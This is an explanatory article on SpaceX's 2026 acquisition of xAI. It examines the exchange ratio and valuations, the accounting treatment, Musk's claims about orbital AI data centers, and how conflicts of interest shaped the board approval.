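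Google bought space on a SpaceX rocket for its prototype, so an AI company can at least test computing in orbit without a merger. Doing it on a large scale may be harder. Dina reports that Starcloud will have difficulty booking launches after SpaceX retires Falcon 9 in 2028. A company that depends on SpaceX for thousands of launches would also be relying on a competitor that has its own constellation to launch.

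As part of SpaceX, xAI is less exposed to that problem. But a long-term launch contract could have given it much of the same protection, and Musk was unusually well placed to arrange one.

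## The terms of the deal and whether it was a record

SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI four days after the first news reports of their talks. It gave 0.1433 of its shares for each xAI share, which valued xAI at about $250 billion. News reports called the deal the largest acquisition in history, which is true only without adjusting for inflation. Musk controlled both of the companies that set the price.

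### From the first reports to the closing

On 21 January 2026 SpaceX set up two companies in Nevada, K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. The filings did not state the companies' purpose, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. On 29 January Reuters reported that SpaceX and xAI were discussing an exchange of shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX In Merger Talks With xAI Ahead of IPO, Reuters Reports* (2026). Some investors wanted SpaceX to combine with Tesla instead, and Outlook Business' *SpaceX Likely to Merge with Elon Musk’s Tesla or xAI* treated both deals as possible.

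The companies signed their contract on Saturday 31 January. Musk signed for xAI, and SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, signed for SpaceX and both K2 companies. The merger took legal effect on Monday 2 February, the day SpaceX announced it. The contract, SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), became public later as an exhibit to the prospectus.

Large mergers usually take months to close, partly because governments review them. The contract for this one required the consent of both companies' shareholders and the absence of any law or court order forbidding the merger, but it did not make closing depend on any regulator's approval. Republic Bharat (2026) said regulators might look at the deal, given Musk's several roles and SpaceX's billions of dollars in federal contracts.

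The contract mentions filings under antitrust and foreign-investment laws but doesn't specify whether either company had to make any. It also mentions a possible notice to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors that handle classified information. US law normally requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities of a merger this large and then wait 30 days before closing. Companies that the same person already controls are exempt, which probably explains how SpaceX and xAI could close the deal two days after signing.

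### Two mergers in one day

The purchase took two steps. First, K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into xAI, which made xAI a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. Immediately afterward, xAI merged into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. SpaceX therefore owns xAI's business outright, but xAI's contracts and debts stayed in a separate legal entity.

The companies carried out the merger in two steps because they wanted the US tax authorities to treat the whole transaction as a reorganization. In a reorganization, shareholders who swap one company's stock for another's generally owe no tax until they sell.

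Most xAI stock became SpaceX class A stock, and xAI's high-vote stock became SpaceX's high-vote class B stock. Investors who had agreed to buy xAI's Series E shares but had not yet paid for them got the right to buy SpaceX shares instead, at the same exchange ratio.

### What SpaceX disclosed and what unnamed people reported

SpaceX announced the purchase on its website without giving a price. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*, reported the next day that the terms "were not disclosed". All the numbers in the early coverage came from anonymous sources or internal messages to staff. One anonymous source gave Reuters the two valuations, the exchange ratio and the cash price, in a story that Pakistan Today ran as *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Bloomberg got the $1.25 trillion total from people who described a memo to employees.

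SpaceX's later documents make it possible to check these numbers.

| Term | Source in February 2026 | SpaceX's later documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1433 SpaceX shares per xAI share | Unnamed person | Confirmed in the contract |
| Cash option of $75.46 per xAI share | Unnamed person | Confirmed, but open to more people than reported |
| About $527 per SpaceX share | Unnamed person | $526.59 in the contract |
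| xAI worth $250 billion | Unnamed people | Fits xAI's share count |
| Combined company worth $1.25 trillion | Unnamed people, citing a memo to staff | Roughly fits SpaceX's share count |

SpaceX offered the cash option to xAI's current and former employees, contractors, consultants and directors, except Musk and his trust. Pakistan Today had described it more narrowly, as a choice for "some xAI executives", but the early reports were otherwise accurate. Those eligible had until 27 February to decide. They could sell ordinary shares and Series A shares that they fully owned, but not shares they had yet to earn. Outside investors had to take SpaceX stock, although Nevada law let those who had not consented to the merger demand the "fair value" of their shares in cash.

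The share counts in the contract roughly support xAI's $250 billion valuation. On 30 January xAI had 3.19 billion shares outstanding, worth $241 billion at $75.46 each. (SpaceX already owned some of them and canceled those at the closing.) Investors had agreed to buy another 35 million, and staff could receive up to 114 million more, mostly through options and stock awards. These additional shares bring the total to $252 billion, though the true figure is slightly lower because staff must pay to exercise their options.

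One Wikipedia page gives xAI's value as $125 billion. That would make each xAI share worth less than $40, about half the cash price SpaceX offered xAI's staff for their shares, so the page is almost certainly wrong.

The reported combined value of $1.25 trillion is harder to check. By the end of March, SpaceX had about 12.5 billion shares, adjusted for the five-for-one split of May 2026. At the merger price, they come to $1.32 trillion, but that includes a billion shares that Musk earns only if SpaceX meets its market-value targets and settles Mars. Without those shares, the total is $1.21 trillion, so the reported figure falls between the two.

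### What happened to 1,000 xAI shares

The exchange ratio and the cash price imply that 0.1433 of a SpaceX share was worth $75.46, so a whole share was worth about $526.59 ($75.46 ÷ 0.1433). Adjusted for the later five-for-one split, that is $105.32 a share.

Fortune mistakenly gave $526.59 as the price of an xAI share. At that price xAI alone would have been worth about $1.7 trillion, more than the combined company.

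An xAI employee who fully owned 1,000 ordinary shares could have sold them for $75,460 in cash. Otherwise, the exchange ratio converted them into 143.3 SpaceX shares, which SpaceX rounded up to 144. These were worth $75,829 at the merger price, $369 more than the cash option because of the rounding.

The split turned the 144 shares into 720. In June SpaceX expected to sell stock to the public at $135 a share. At that price the 720 shares would be worth $97,200, or 29% more than the cash. The employee could not have collected that sum at once, because agreements with SpaceX and its banks barred most existing shareholders from selling for up to 180 days, with some earlier release dates.

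Investors' gains depended heavily on when they had bought. SpaceX's terms valued 1,000 xAI shares at $75,460. A fund that bought that many in the Series A in 2023 had paid $1,000, while one that bought them in the Series E, a few weeks before the deal, had paid the full $75,460.

### How the companies arrived at their valuations

xAI's valuation came from the Series E, whose purchase agreement was dated 19 December 2025. SpaceX used the same price of $75.46 and applied it to every xAI share. KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* cited an earlier valuation of $230 billion, so xAI may seem to have gained $20 billion. But the price per share had not changed. The increase came from counting more shares, including those that staff might receive later.

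Applying one price to every share probably overstates xAI's value. The Series E investors bought preferred stock, which is usually worth more than ordinary shares because it has protections they lack. They also bought only about 8% of xAI's shares, so their purchase is weak evidence of what a buyer would have paid for the whole company.

SpaceX's $1 trillion valuation had a similar starting point, a December 2025 sale of insiders' stock that valued the company at about $800 billion. SpaceX had aimed for $421 a share, according to The Decoder's *Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. The merger price of $526.59 was 25% higher, which accounts for the whole increase from $800 billion to $1 trillion.

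The table shows how SpaceX's share price rose over 13 months, with every figure adjusted for the split.

| Date | Basis of the price | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Appraisal for staff stock options | $37.00 |
| October 2025 | Appraisal for staff stock options | $42.40 |
| December 2025 | Target price in insider share sale | $84.20 |
| February 2026 | Merger with xAI | $105.32 |
| June 2026 | Expected price in public offering | $135.00 |

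The appraisals and the sale prices are not fully comparable, because appraisers commonly reduce the value of shares that are hard to sell. Even so, the rise from December to February is steep for a company whose business had changed little. Expectations of a public offering may explain much of the rise. KSL reported, again citing unnamed people, that the offering might value the company at more than $1.5 trillion.

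The increase also affected how the two companies' shareholders divided the combined company. SpaceX raised the price of its own stock by 25% from the December sale and left xAI's at the Series E level. If it had used the latest sale price for both, a holder of 1,000 xAI shares would have received about 179 SpaceX shares (1,000 × $75.46 ÷ $421) instead of 144. xAI's owners therefore got a fifth less stock than the latest prices implied. They did not necessarily get too little, since the Series E price may have been too high.

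### Whether it was the largest acquisition ever

KSL called the deal a record based on figures from LSEG, a financial data company. According to LSEG, the previous record was the British mobile operator Vodafone's $203 billion takeover of the German company Mannesmann in 2000. The xAI deal, at $250 billion, was 23% larger. Counting only the shares already issued, it was worth $241 billion, which is still more than the Mannesmann takeover.

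But Vodafone's purchase of Mannesmann in 2000 was larger after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices rose by roughly 90% between early 2000 and early 2026, so Vodafone paid around $385 billion in 2026 dollars. xAI's price was about a third lower. Adding the $22 billion that xAI and X owed at the end of 2025 would raise xAI's price to $272 billion, still well below what Vodafone paid.

The $1.25 trillion figure is the combined value of SpaceX and xAI. It is far higher than both versions of the old record, but it isn't the purchase price, because SpaceX bought only xAI and already owned its rockets and Starlink.

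Vodafone's price for Mannesmann also faced a much harder test. Both companies were listed, so investors could compare the offer with daily share prices. Mannesmann's managers opposed the bid, and Vodafone had to raise its offer before enough shareholders accepted. The final price may still have been foolish, but the buyer and seller who settled it had opposing interests.

### Why the price is weak evidence of xAI's value

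SpaceX and xAI hired separate law firms (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*), but Musk ran both companies and owned large stakes in them. If SpaceX paid too much, he lost as a SpaceX shareholder but also gained as an xAI shareholder, a gain that an ordinary buyer who overpays doesn't get.

The contract has few of the protections that independent buyers usually want. A company spending $250 billion would normally ask the seller to vouch for its accounts, its debts and the lawsuits against it. xAI vouched for little more than its legal existence, share counts and authority to sign, and even those assurances expired at closing. A reasonable explanation is that SpaceX needed fewer promises because its chief executive also ran xAI and knew the business well, but that dual role also confirms that the two companies were not bargaining as strangers would.

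The $250 billion price was even less meaningful because SpaceX paid in stock. Nobody had to raise that sum, and the shareholders' stakes in the combined company depended only on the ratio between the two companies' valuations.

The cash option gave SpaceX some reason to set the price carefully, because it had to pay $75.46 for each eligible share that xAI's staff chose to sell. But ordinary and Series A shares held by staff were only part of the company, and a buyer may be willing to pay generously to keep employees happy. The Series E is better evidence of xAI's value, because investors paid $19.4 billion in cash for their shares. If those investors judged xAI well, it supports a value near $250 billion, and the merger adds little further evidence.

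### How the merger appears in SpaceX's accounts

Accounting rules also distinguish this merger from an ordinary purchase. Suppose an independent buyer pays $250 for a company whose books show assets of $30 after subtracting its debts. The buyer revalues the assets at current prices, perhaps at $50, and records the other $200 as goodwill, the part of the price that it cannot assign to any particular asset. If the business later disappoints, the buyer may have to write down the goodwill and report a loss.

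When one person controls both companies, accounting rules treat their merger as a reorganization. The buyer records the seller's assets and liabilities at their existing book values and adds no new goodwill, whatever price the companies chose. SpaceX accounted for xAI this way, so the $250 billion valuation did not add $250 billion to its assets. SpaceX also has no goodwill from the merger to write down if xAI turns out to be worth less. The purchase of Twitter from independent shareholders did not qualify for this treatment, and in 2023 X's owners wrote down its brand by $3.8 billion.

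The same rules are why SpaceX's restated results include xAI and X. Its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion and net loss of $4.9 billion include both businesses, although it owned neither that year. An ordinary buyer would have included their results only from the day of the purchase.

The restatement makes one year easier to compare with the next. The acquisition alone does not make revenue jump in February 2026, so the reported growth comes from the businesses themselves.

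## What Musk's memo claimed about computing in space

Musk titled the memo announcing the merger "xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity's Future" and devoted most of it to data centers in orbit. He did not mention the price, the exchange ratio or Grok, nor did he say what the satellites would cost, where their chips would come from or when the first one would launch. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reprinted nearly all of the text.

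### Electricity on the ground

Musk wrote that AI's demand for electricity "simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions, even in the near term". Mogensen quoted the condition that ended the sentence, "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment". *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) omitted that condition, so the quotation reads as a claim that meeting the demand on Earth is impossible.

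There is good evidence that a lack of power is delaying data centers in the United States. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the binding constraint on computing capacity. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, developers wait up to seven years for power. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data centers planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and transformers took four or five years to arrive. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) also lists shortages of skilled labor and opposition from local residents as obstacles.

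Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reported that data centers' demand for power was growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%, but the 19% is growth from a small base. Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, so a 19% increase in their use would have raised the national total by less than 1%. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argued that America has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it where data centers need it. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) also describes the problem as mainly local.

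By June 2026 chips may have become scarcer than power. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that spare capacity on US regional grids fell from 70 gigawatts in 2021 to 18 in 2025, and forecast a shortfall from 2027. It still estimated that data-center capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to 338 in 2030. Developers would convert bitcoin mines, which already have grid connections, and generate their own power on site. On-site power costs roughly $110 to $170 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $150 from the grid in major US markets. The 338-gigawatt figure is optimistic because it includes unannounced projects.

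Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* similarly concludes that manufacturers can build more gas turbines and that companies willing to pay more can combine gas, solar panels and batteries. Musk, however, said on a podcast a few days after the merger that turbine makers had sold out through 2030, according to Slashdot's *Musk Predicts SpaceX Will Launch More AI Compute Per Year*.

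Musk's own companies kept building data centers on the ground. In January 2026, Mississippi officials announced that xAI would spend $20 billion on one there (Fortune, 2026). By August, according to SemiAnalysis, Musk was aiming to add 6 to 8 gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2027, up to ten times what xAI had at the end of 2025. These plans are hard to reconcile with the idea that facilities on the ground cannot meet demand "even in the near term". The evidence suggests that power shortages make data centers slower and more expensive to build, but do not yet set a firm limit on how much can be built.

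The claim about hardship is harder to test, because people disagree about how much noise, pollution or higher electricity bills should count. Orbital data centers would also harm the environment. Satellites in low orbit burn up in the atmosphere after about five years, so launching a million metric tons a year would eventually bring the same amount back down each year. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which only 10,000 tons a year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5°C.

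Moving to orbit would not ease the chip shortage either. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of power, including cooling and other equipment. Musk wanted to launch 100 gigawatts every year, more than three times as much. By Nishball and colleagues' figures, that many chips would take about 35 million silicon wafers, roughly twice the annual output of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, though most of the wafers would be for memory that other companies make. SpaceX's *STARMIND*, the web page for its planned AI satellites, later listed chips among the constraints the company must solve.

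Musk's long-term argument for space is stronger. The United States generated 4,400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 500 gigawatts. Adding 100 gigawatts of data centers a year would use another fifth of that output each year, and finding sites and fuel would become very difficult. But demand would have to grow enormously first. Gillett cites a projection that all the world's AI computing would draw about 100 gigawatts in 2030, as much as Musk proposed to launch in a single year.

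### Sunlight and running costs

Musk promised "near-constant solar power with little operating or maintenance costs". Solar power is near-constant in some orbits. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a satellite in an ordinary low orbit is in sunlight about 60% of the time. In the kind of sun-synchronous orbit that Google plans to use for Suncatcher, a satellite spends at most 35 minutes a day in the Earth's shadow.

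According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX applied to put some satellites in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator. Satellites in the 30-degree orbits would pass through the Earth's shadow on nearly every lap, so they would need large batteries or would have to stop computing in the dark.

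Free sunlight would also save little compared with the cost of construction. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of energy a year. Five years of free power would therefore save about $3 billion, or 5% to 9% of the construction cost. If building and launching the satellites cost even 10% more than building on the ground, the extra cost would exceed the saving.

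The memo first said the satellites would need "little" maintenance, and later said they would need none. The later claim is true in that nobody would visit the satellites to repair them, but chips would still fail. On the ground, 3% to 6% of the AI chips in a cluster need human attention each year, according to Nishball and colleagues. If the same share failed in orbit and stayed broken, a satellite would lose 14% to 27% of its chips over five years. SpaceX would also have to replace whole satellites as they wore out. If it launched 100 gigawatts of satellites a year and each lasted five years, the fleet would stop growing at about 500 gigawatts, and later launches would only replace old satellites.

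### A million tons a year

Musk based the plan on launching a million tons of satellites a year. If each ton provides 100 kilowatts of computing, this would add 100 gigawatts every year. Musk assumed that each Starship flight would carry 200 tons, which would require about 14 flights a day. At 100 tons per flight, it would take 10,000 flights a year, or about 27 a day.

SpaceX put 2,213 tons into orbit in 2025, so it would have to launch about 450 times as much. Starship would carry 100 tons per flight instead of Falcon's 13, a gain of about seven and a half times, so SpaceX would also have to fly 60 times as often as it did in 2025.

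Musk accepted the figure of 10,000 flights a year when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it to him. He suggested that 20 to 30 Starships could make them, Fortune (2026) reported, so each would fly about once a day. The fleet would make about 27 flights a day, whereas Starship had made 11 test flights in total before the merger.

The number of flights also depends on how much power the satellites provide per ton. Patel estimates roughly 50 kilowatts per ton for Starlink satellites. SpaceX gives a figure of 70 for AI1, the first version of its AI satellite. The table shows how many flights SpaceX would need for 100 gigawatts a year at each level.

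| Power per ton | Flights a year at 100 tons each | Flights a day | Flights a year at 200 tons each | Flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW (memo) | 10,000 | 27 | 5,000 | 14 |
| 70 kW (AI1) | 14,300 | 39 | 7,100 | 20 |
| 50 kW (Starlink) | 20,000 | 55 | 10,000 | 27 |

The launch rate is therefore the boldest assumption in the calculation. Getting about twice the power per ton of a Starlink satellite is a hard engineering problem, but SpaceX would also have to launch hundreds of times the tonnage it does now.

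Reaching 100 gigawatts a year would also require far more factories. Each AI1 satellite is to provide 120 kilowatts on average, so SpaceX would have to build about 830,000 a year, or 16,000 a week. Its plant in Redmond, Washington, makes roughly 70 Starlink satellites a week, according to Universe Today.

Musk described a constellation of a million satellites as a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use all the energy its star gives off. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the power of the whole constellation at 120 gigawatts. At the memo's rate of a million tons, or 100 gigawatts, a year, SpaceX would finish it in little more than a year. SpaceX could instead build it over decades, but would then add only a few gigawatts a year, far below the memo's rate.

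### When space would become cheapest

Musk estimated that orbit would become the cheapest place for AI computing "within 2 to 3 years", or between February 2028 and February 2029 (Forrester, 2026, *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI*). He gave no calculation of the cost of computing in orbit or on Earth.

SpaceX published the memo on its website in February 2026. Van Berkel cites that page but dates the forecast to October 2025, which would make it due four months earlier. Musk had been using similar figures for at least two months when the memo came out. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Targets 1 Megaton Per Year For AI Satellites* (2025), published on 8 December, quotes a post in which he mentioned a million tons and 100 gigawatts a year, and factories on the Moon.

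Fortune (2026) reported that Musk made the same cost forecast at Davos in January. Later that month, he gave a date for the 100 gigawatts, according to GMT8 Press' *Musk said that the number of AI satellites launched into space* (2026). SpaceX's application to the FCC, which Via Satellite (2026) described, contained the same calculation as the memo but a vaguer forecast.

| Date | Occasion | When space becomes cheapest | AI satellites launched per year |
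|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Post on X | In under 3 years | 100 GW, no date |
| January 2026 | Davos | Within 2 years, or 3 at the latest | – |
| January 2026 | Post on X | – | 100 GW in 3 to 4 years |
| 30 January 2026 | FCC application | "Within a few years" | 100 GW, no date |
| 2 February 2026 | Merger memo | In 2 to 3 years | 100 GW, no date |
| February 2026 | Patel's podcast | In about 3 years | A few hundred GW in about 5 years |

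The dates are fairly consistent, but Musk assumed 100 kilowatts per satellite in December, while SpaceX was assuming 100 kilowatts per ton by the end of January. These are equivalent only if each satellite weighs one ton. Based on SpaceX's figures, AI1 should weigh about two tons, so a million tons of satellites at 100 kilowatts each would provide about 50 gigawatts.

Other forecasts are much later. Nishball and colleagues expect computing in orbit to cost the same as on the ground in about 2040, or in the early 2030s if building on the ground becomes much harder. SpaceX was also more cautious in its prospectus, warning that it might be impossible to determine when it would reach 100 gigawatts a year.

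The coming share sale gave Musk a financial reason to be optimistic. Tim Farrar, an analyst quoted in Via Satellite, called orbital data centers a "Rorschach test" for investors and argued that Starlink alone did not justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Musk's forecast could still be right, but with so much money at stake, he should have published a calculation to support it.

### A terawatt a year and factories on the Moon

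Musk saw "a path to launching 1 TW/year from Earth". A terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts, about twice the average output of all US power plants. At 100 kilowatts per ton, SpaceX would need to launch 10 million tons of satellites a year. Even if every Starship carried 200 tons, one would have to launch about every ten minutes.

The launch rate in the memo falls well short of the terawatt goal. Musk described hourly flights of 200 tons each, which he expected to carry "millions" of tons a year. They would carry 1.75 million tons, enough for 175 gigawatts. He didn't explain how SpaceX would make up the difference. According to Scientific American, he repeated the larger goal on an earnings call in the summer of 2026, when he talked of "ultimately 10 million tons per year".

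To go beyond a terawatt, Musk wanted to make satellites on the Moon from local materials. An electromagnetic mass driver, a long track that accelerates cargo with magnets, would throw them into deep space without rockets. The Moon suits such a device because it has weak gravity and almost no air. In the memo, Musk expected to launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year this way. He gave no date, though in January he had said 100 terawatts a year would take more than ten years. According to Nishball and colleagues, his SpaceX pay includes up to 302 million class B shares if the company reaches 100 terawatts a year of data centers away from Earth.

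Musk wrote that the lunar factories would make it possible to use a significant percentage of the Sun's power. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts. At 1,000 terawatts of new capacity a year, and assuming solar panels turn 30% of the light they catch into electricity, capturing 1% of the Sun's output would take more than a billion years.

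## Who approved the merger when Musk controlled both companies

Each company's board decided what its own company was worth. Musk was a director of both companies and held most of the votes in each. It is unclear which directors voted on the merger, whether Musk abstained, or whether independent directors reviewed it separately.

### What Musk stood to gain from the price

Someone who owns 40% of both companies in a merger gets 40% of the combined company at any exchange ratio. If the buyer overpays, an owner with a larger share of the seller than of the buyer gains, and one with a larger share of the buyer loses.

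Forbes estimated that Musk held 42% of SpaceX and 49% of xAI before the merger, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s Fortune Crosses $800 bn*. For every extra dollar that went from SpaceX's owners to xAI's, he therefore gained 49 cents and lost 42, a net gain of 7 cents.

The table compares the actual terms with a hypothetical case in which the companies valued xAI at half as much. It assumes that the combined company is worth $1.25 trillion in both cases. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

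| Owners | Stake with xAI at $250 billion | Stake with xAI at $125 billion | Gain from the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 542.5 | 534.7 | 7.8 |
| Other xAI shareholders | 127.5 | 70.8 | 56.7 |
| Other SpaceX shareholders | 580.0 | 644.4 | −64.4 |

If xAI was worth only $125 billion, the merger cost SpaceX's other shareholders $64 billion. Most of that would have gone to xAI's other investors, and Musk's gain would have been about 1.5% of his stake.

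Forbes put Musk's share of the combined company at 43%, NewsX reported. The ownership table in SpaceX's prospectus gives a similar 42.4%, or about 4.77 billion of 11.23 billion shares on 1 May 2026, excluding his options and the shares he had yet to earn.

Forbes calculated that the deal added $84 billion to Musk's fortune. The deal raised SpaceX's valuation from $800 billion to $1 trillion, and his 42% share of that increase accounts for the full $84 billion. The gain reflects a higher price for shares he already owned, so it doesn't show that he profited at other shareholders' expense.

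Musk had a stronger interest in whether the merger happened at all. His xAI stake was worth about $122 billion on paper, and the company would soon need another very large sum from investors. xAI had also granted him a stock award in November 2025, tied to 12 valuation targets. xAI reached the first target before the merger, and SpaceX gave him 25.2 million shares for it, worth $2.7 billion at the merger price. In March, SpaceX canceled those shares and the rest of the award, and gave him the 302 million restricted shares that depend on data centers away from Earth.

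### How the boards set the valuations

The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the process from investor documents and unnamed sources, in an article that To Vima republished. Work on the deal accelerated around November 2025. In January, Morgan Stanley bankers valued SpaceX at up to $1.26 trillion and xAI at up to $294 billion. SpaceX's board settled on $1 trillion as of 30 January, and xAI's board chose $250 billion. The companies signed the contract the next day.

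Morgan Stanley worked for both companies. In most mergers, each company hires its own bank to argue for a better price. Morgan Stanley also gave no fairness opinion, which is a bank's formal statement that the price is fair to a company's shareholders. The Journal noted that private companies often do without one. These opinions offer shareholders limited protection, because the company that wants the deal usually pays for them.

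SpaceX and xAI used separate law firms, but xAI's firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had handled several deals for Musk's companies since two of its partners joined in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk’s SpaceX, xAI Merger* (2026).

xAI's owners got 20% of the combined company, which some SpaceX investors told the Journal was too much. Morgan Stanley's two highest valuations would have given them 18.9%, or about $13.5 billion less. The prices at which each company had last sold stock would have given them 23.8%. The agreed split was within the range of the available evidence, though that evidence was thin. Steve Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, told the Journal that outsiders could not know how accurate the valuations were, because neither company was public.

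The contract required the consent of both companies' shareholders, but Musk could probably provide it himself. According to SpaceX's accounts, he had a majority of the votes in each company, and Electrek put his share of SpaceX's votes at 79%. SpaceX has not reported a separate vote of the other shareholders, and the two days between signing and closing left little time for one. SpaceX's representatives held a call with investors on the day of the closing.

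Companies preparing to list must describe their dealings with directors, executives and large shareholders. In the section of its prospectus on these dealings, SpaceX reports that the $250 billion merger took place and that Musk was a stockholder, director and officer of xAI, but it doesn't explain how either company approved the merger. The same section lists payments as small as the $0.1 million that X paid in 2024 to rent an office from a subsidiary of Musk's Boring Company.

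SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy for reviewing such transactions when it went public, more than four months after buying xAI. The audit committee that would carry out the reviews was to start at the same time.

### The directors and their ties to Musk

Musk, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell and four other directors named in the June prospectus were already on the board in January. Two more joined in February. SpaceX gives only the month, but the board had set the valuation by 30 January, so the two new directors probably took no part in setting it.

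| Director | Joined | Connections | Independent under Nasdaq rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Nosek | 2008 | Co-founded PayPal, which merged with a company of Musk's in 2000 | Yes |
| Steve Jurvetson | 2009 | Tesla director, 2009 to 2020 | Yes |
| Antonio Gracias | 2010 | Former director of Tesla and SolarCity; his firm leases equipment to xAI | No |
| Donald Harrison | 2015 | Executive at Google, a SpaceX investor | Yes |
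| Ira Ehrenpreis | February 2026 | Current Tesla director | Yes |
| Randy Glein | February 2026 | His firm, DFJ Growth, is a SpaceX investor | Yes |

Shotwell works for Musk, who has historically set her salary. Gracias had interests on both sides of the merger. Funds at his firm, Valor, held about 503 million SpaceX shares in May. One of these funds is named VSV II XAI Holdings, which suggests that some of Valor's stock came from xAI. The Journal reported that Valor's leaders had become more involved in running xAI after several of its executives left.

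Valor was also one of xAI's main sources of finance. By the time of the merger, an xAI subsidiary had agreed to pay it $13.6 billion under two equipment leases. A third lease in April raised the total to $20.2 billion. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, so Valor could collect from a much stronger company if xAI ran short of money.

SpaceX counts Ehrenpreis as one of its five independent directors, although he also sits on Tesla's board. Nasdaq's rules mainly concern a director's ties to the listed company, so they don't automatically exclude someone who is close to its chief executive or oversees another company he runs. Courts can look further, and The D&O Diary (2026), a publication about directors' legal liability, notes that judges increasingly consider friendships, financial ties and a director's practical ability to refuse.

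Nosek, Jurvetson and Harrison all met Nasdaq's standard, so SpaceX could have asked them to form a special committee to negotiate for the other shareholders. The Journal's account mentions no such committee. In October 2026, when Musk was promoting a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, both companies formed special committees, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*.

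### How SpaceX and Tesla came to invest in xAI

SpaceX invested in xAI in the summer of 2025, before buying it, the Journal reported. Greverse, a little-known website, gives the amount as $2 billion, but that figure needs better confirmation. SpaceX was also one of xAI's first business customers. Its staff used Spok, a version of Grok that the companies had trained on SpaceX's data.

These ties made a merger look more natural, and some xAI investors wanted Musk's companies to work together more closely. But Musk was also on both sides of the earlier investment, and SpaceX doesn't explain in its chapter on related parties how it approved that investment.

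Tesla announced its own $2 billion investment in xAI in January 2026. At the Series E price of $75.46, this would buy about 26.5 million shares. At the merger's exchange ratio of 0.1433, those would become 3,798,039 SpaceX shares, or 18,990,195 after the five-for-one split. SpaceX's prospectus lists exactly this number, so Tesla got the same terms as other Series E investors.

Tesla received the stock only after a regulatory review period ended on 12 March. SpaceX doesn't name the review, but it was probably the antitrust waiting period. Musk owned only about 20% of Tesla, so the exemption for companies under the same control would not have covered Tesla's purchase.

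Tesla's stake came to less than 0.2% of SpaceX. At the $135 a share that SpaceX expected to charge in its public offering, the stake would be worth $2.56 billion, a gain of 28%. Tesla's directors could not have counted on the merger or the later price when they decided to invest in xAI, so the gain doesn't settle whether the investment was right for Tesla at the time.

Some Tesla shareholders argued that xAI's business should have belonged to Tesla. In lawsuits filed in Delaware in May and June 2024, they accused Musk of taking opportunities from Tesla by buying Twitter and founding xAI (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s Last Dance in Delaware Court Consolidated by Chief Judge*).

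A Delaware judge dismissed the suits on 13 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). She ruled that Tesla's shareholders had voted to have such cases heard in Texas, and did not decide whether Musk had wronged Tesla. The plaintiffs appealed to Delaware's Supreme Court a month later (Price, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*, 2026).

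### The law in Delaware, Texas and Nevada

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has traditionally been strict about deals between a company and the person who controls it. Its courts apply a test called entire fairness, under which the controller usually has to prove that both the price and the process used to reach it were fair.

Delaware's legislature weakened these protections in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware*. In most deals, a controller can now avoid the fairness test by getting approval from either a committee of independent directors or the other shareholders. Musk would still have had to get one of these approvals for the xAI merger or be ready to defend it in court.

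SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Under Senate Bill 29, which Texas passed in 2025, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. To win a lawsuit over the merger, a shareholder must overcome that presumption and generally prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, so showing only that SpaceX paid too much for xAI would not be enough.

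That law automatically covers listed companies, but private ones have to opt in, and it is unclear whether SpaceX had done so by January 2026. If it had not, an older Texas rule applied to deals in which a director has a personal interest. Such a deal can stand if informed, disinterested directors approve it in good faith, if the shareholders do so, or if it is fair to the company.

Texas law doesn't make Musk immune. SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that a Texas company cannot excuse directors from paying damages for disloyalty, bad faith or taking an improper benefit. But a shareholder would struggle to prove any of these without knowing what the board discussed.

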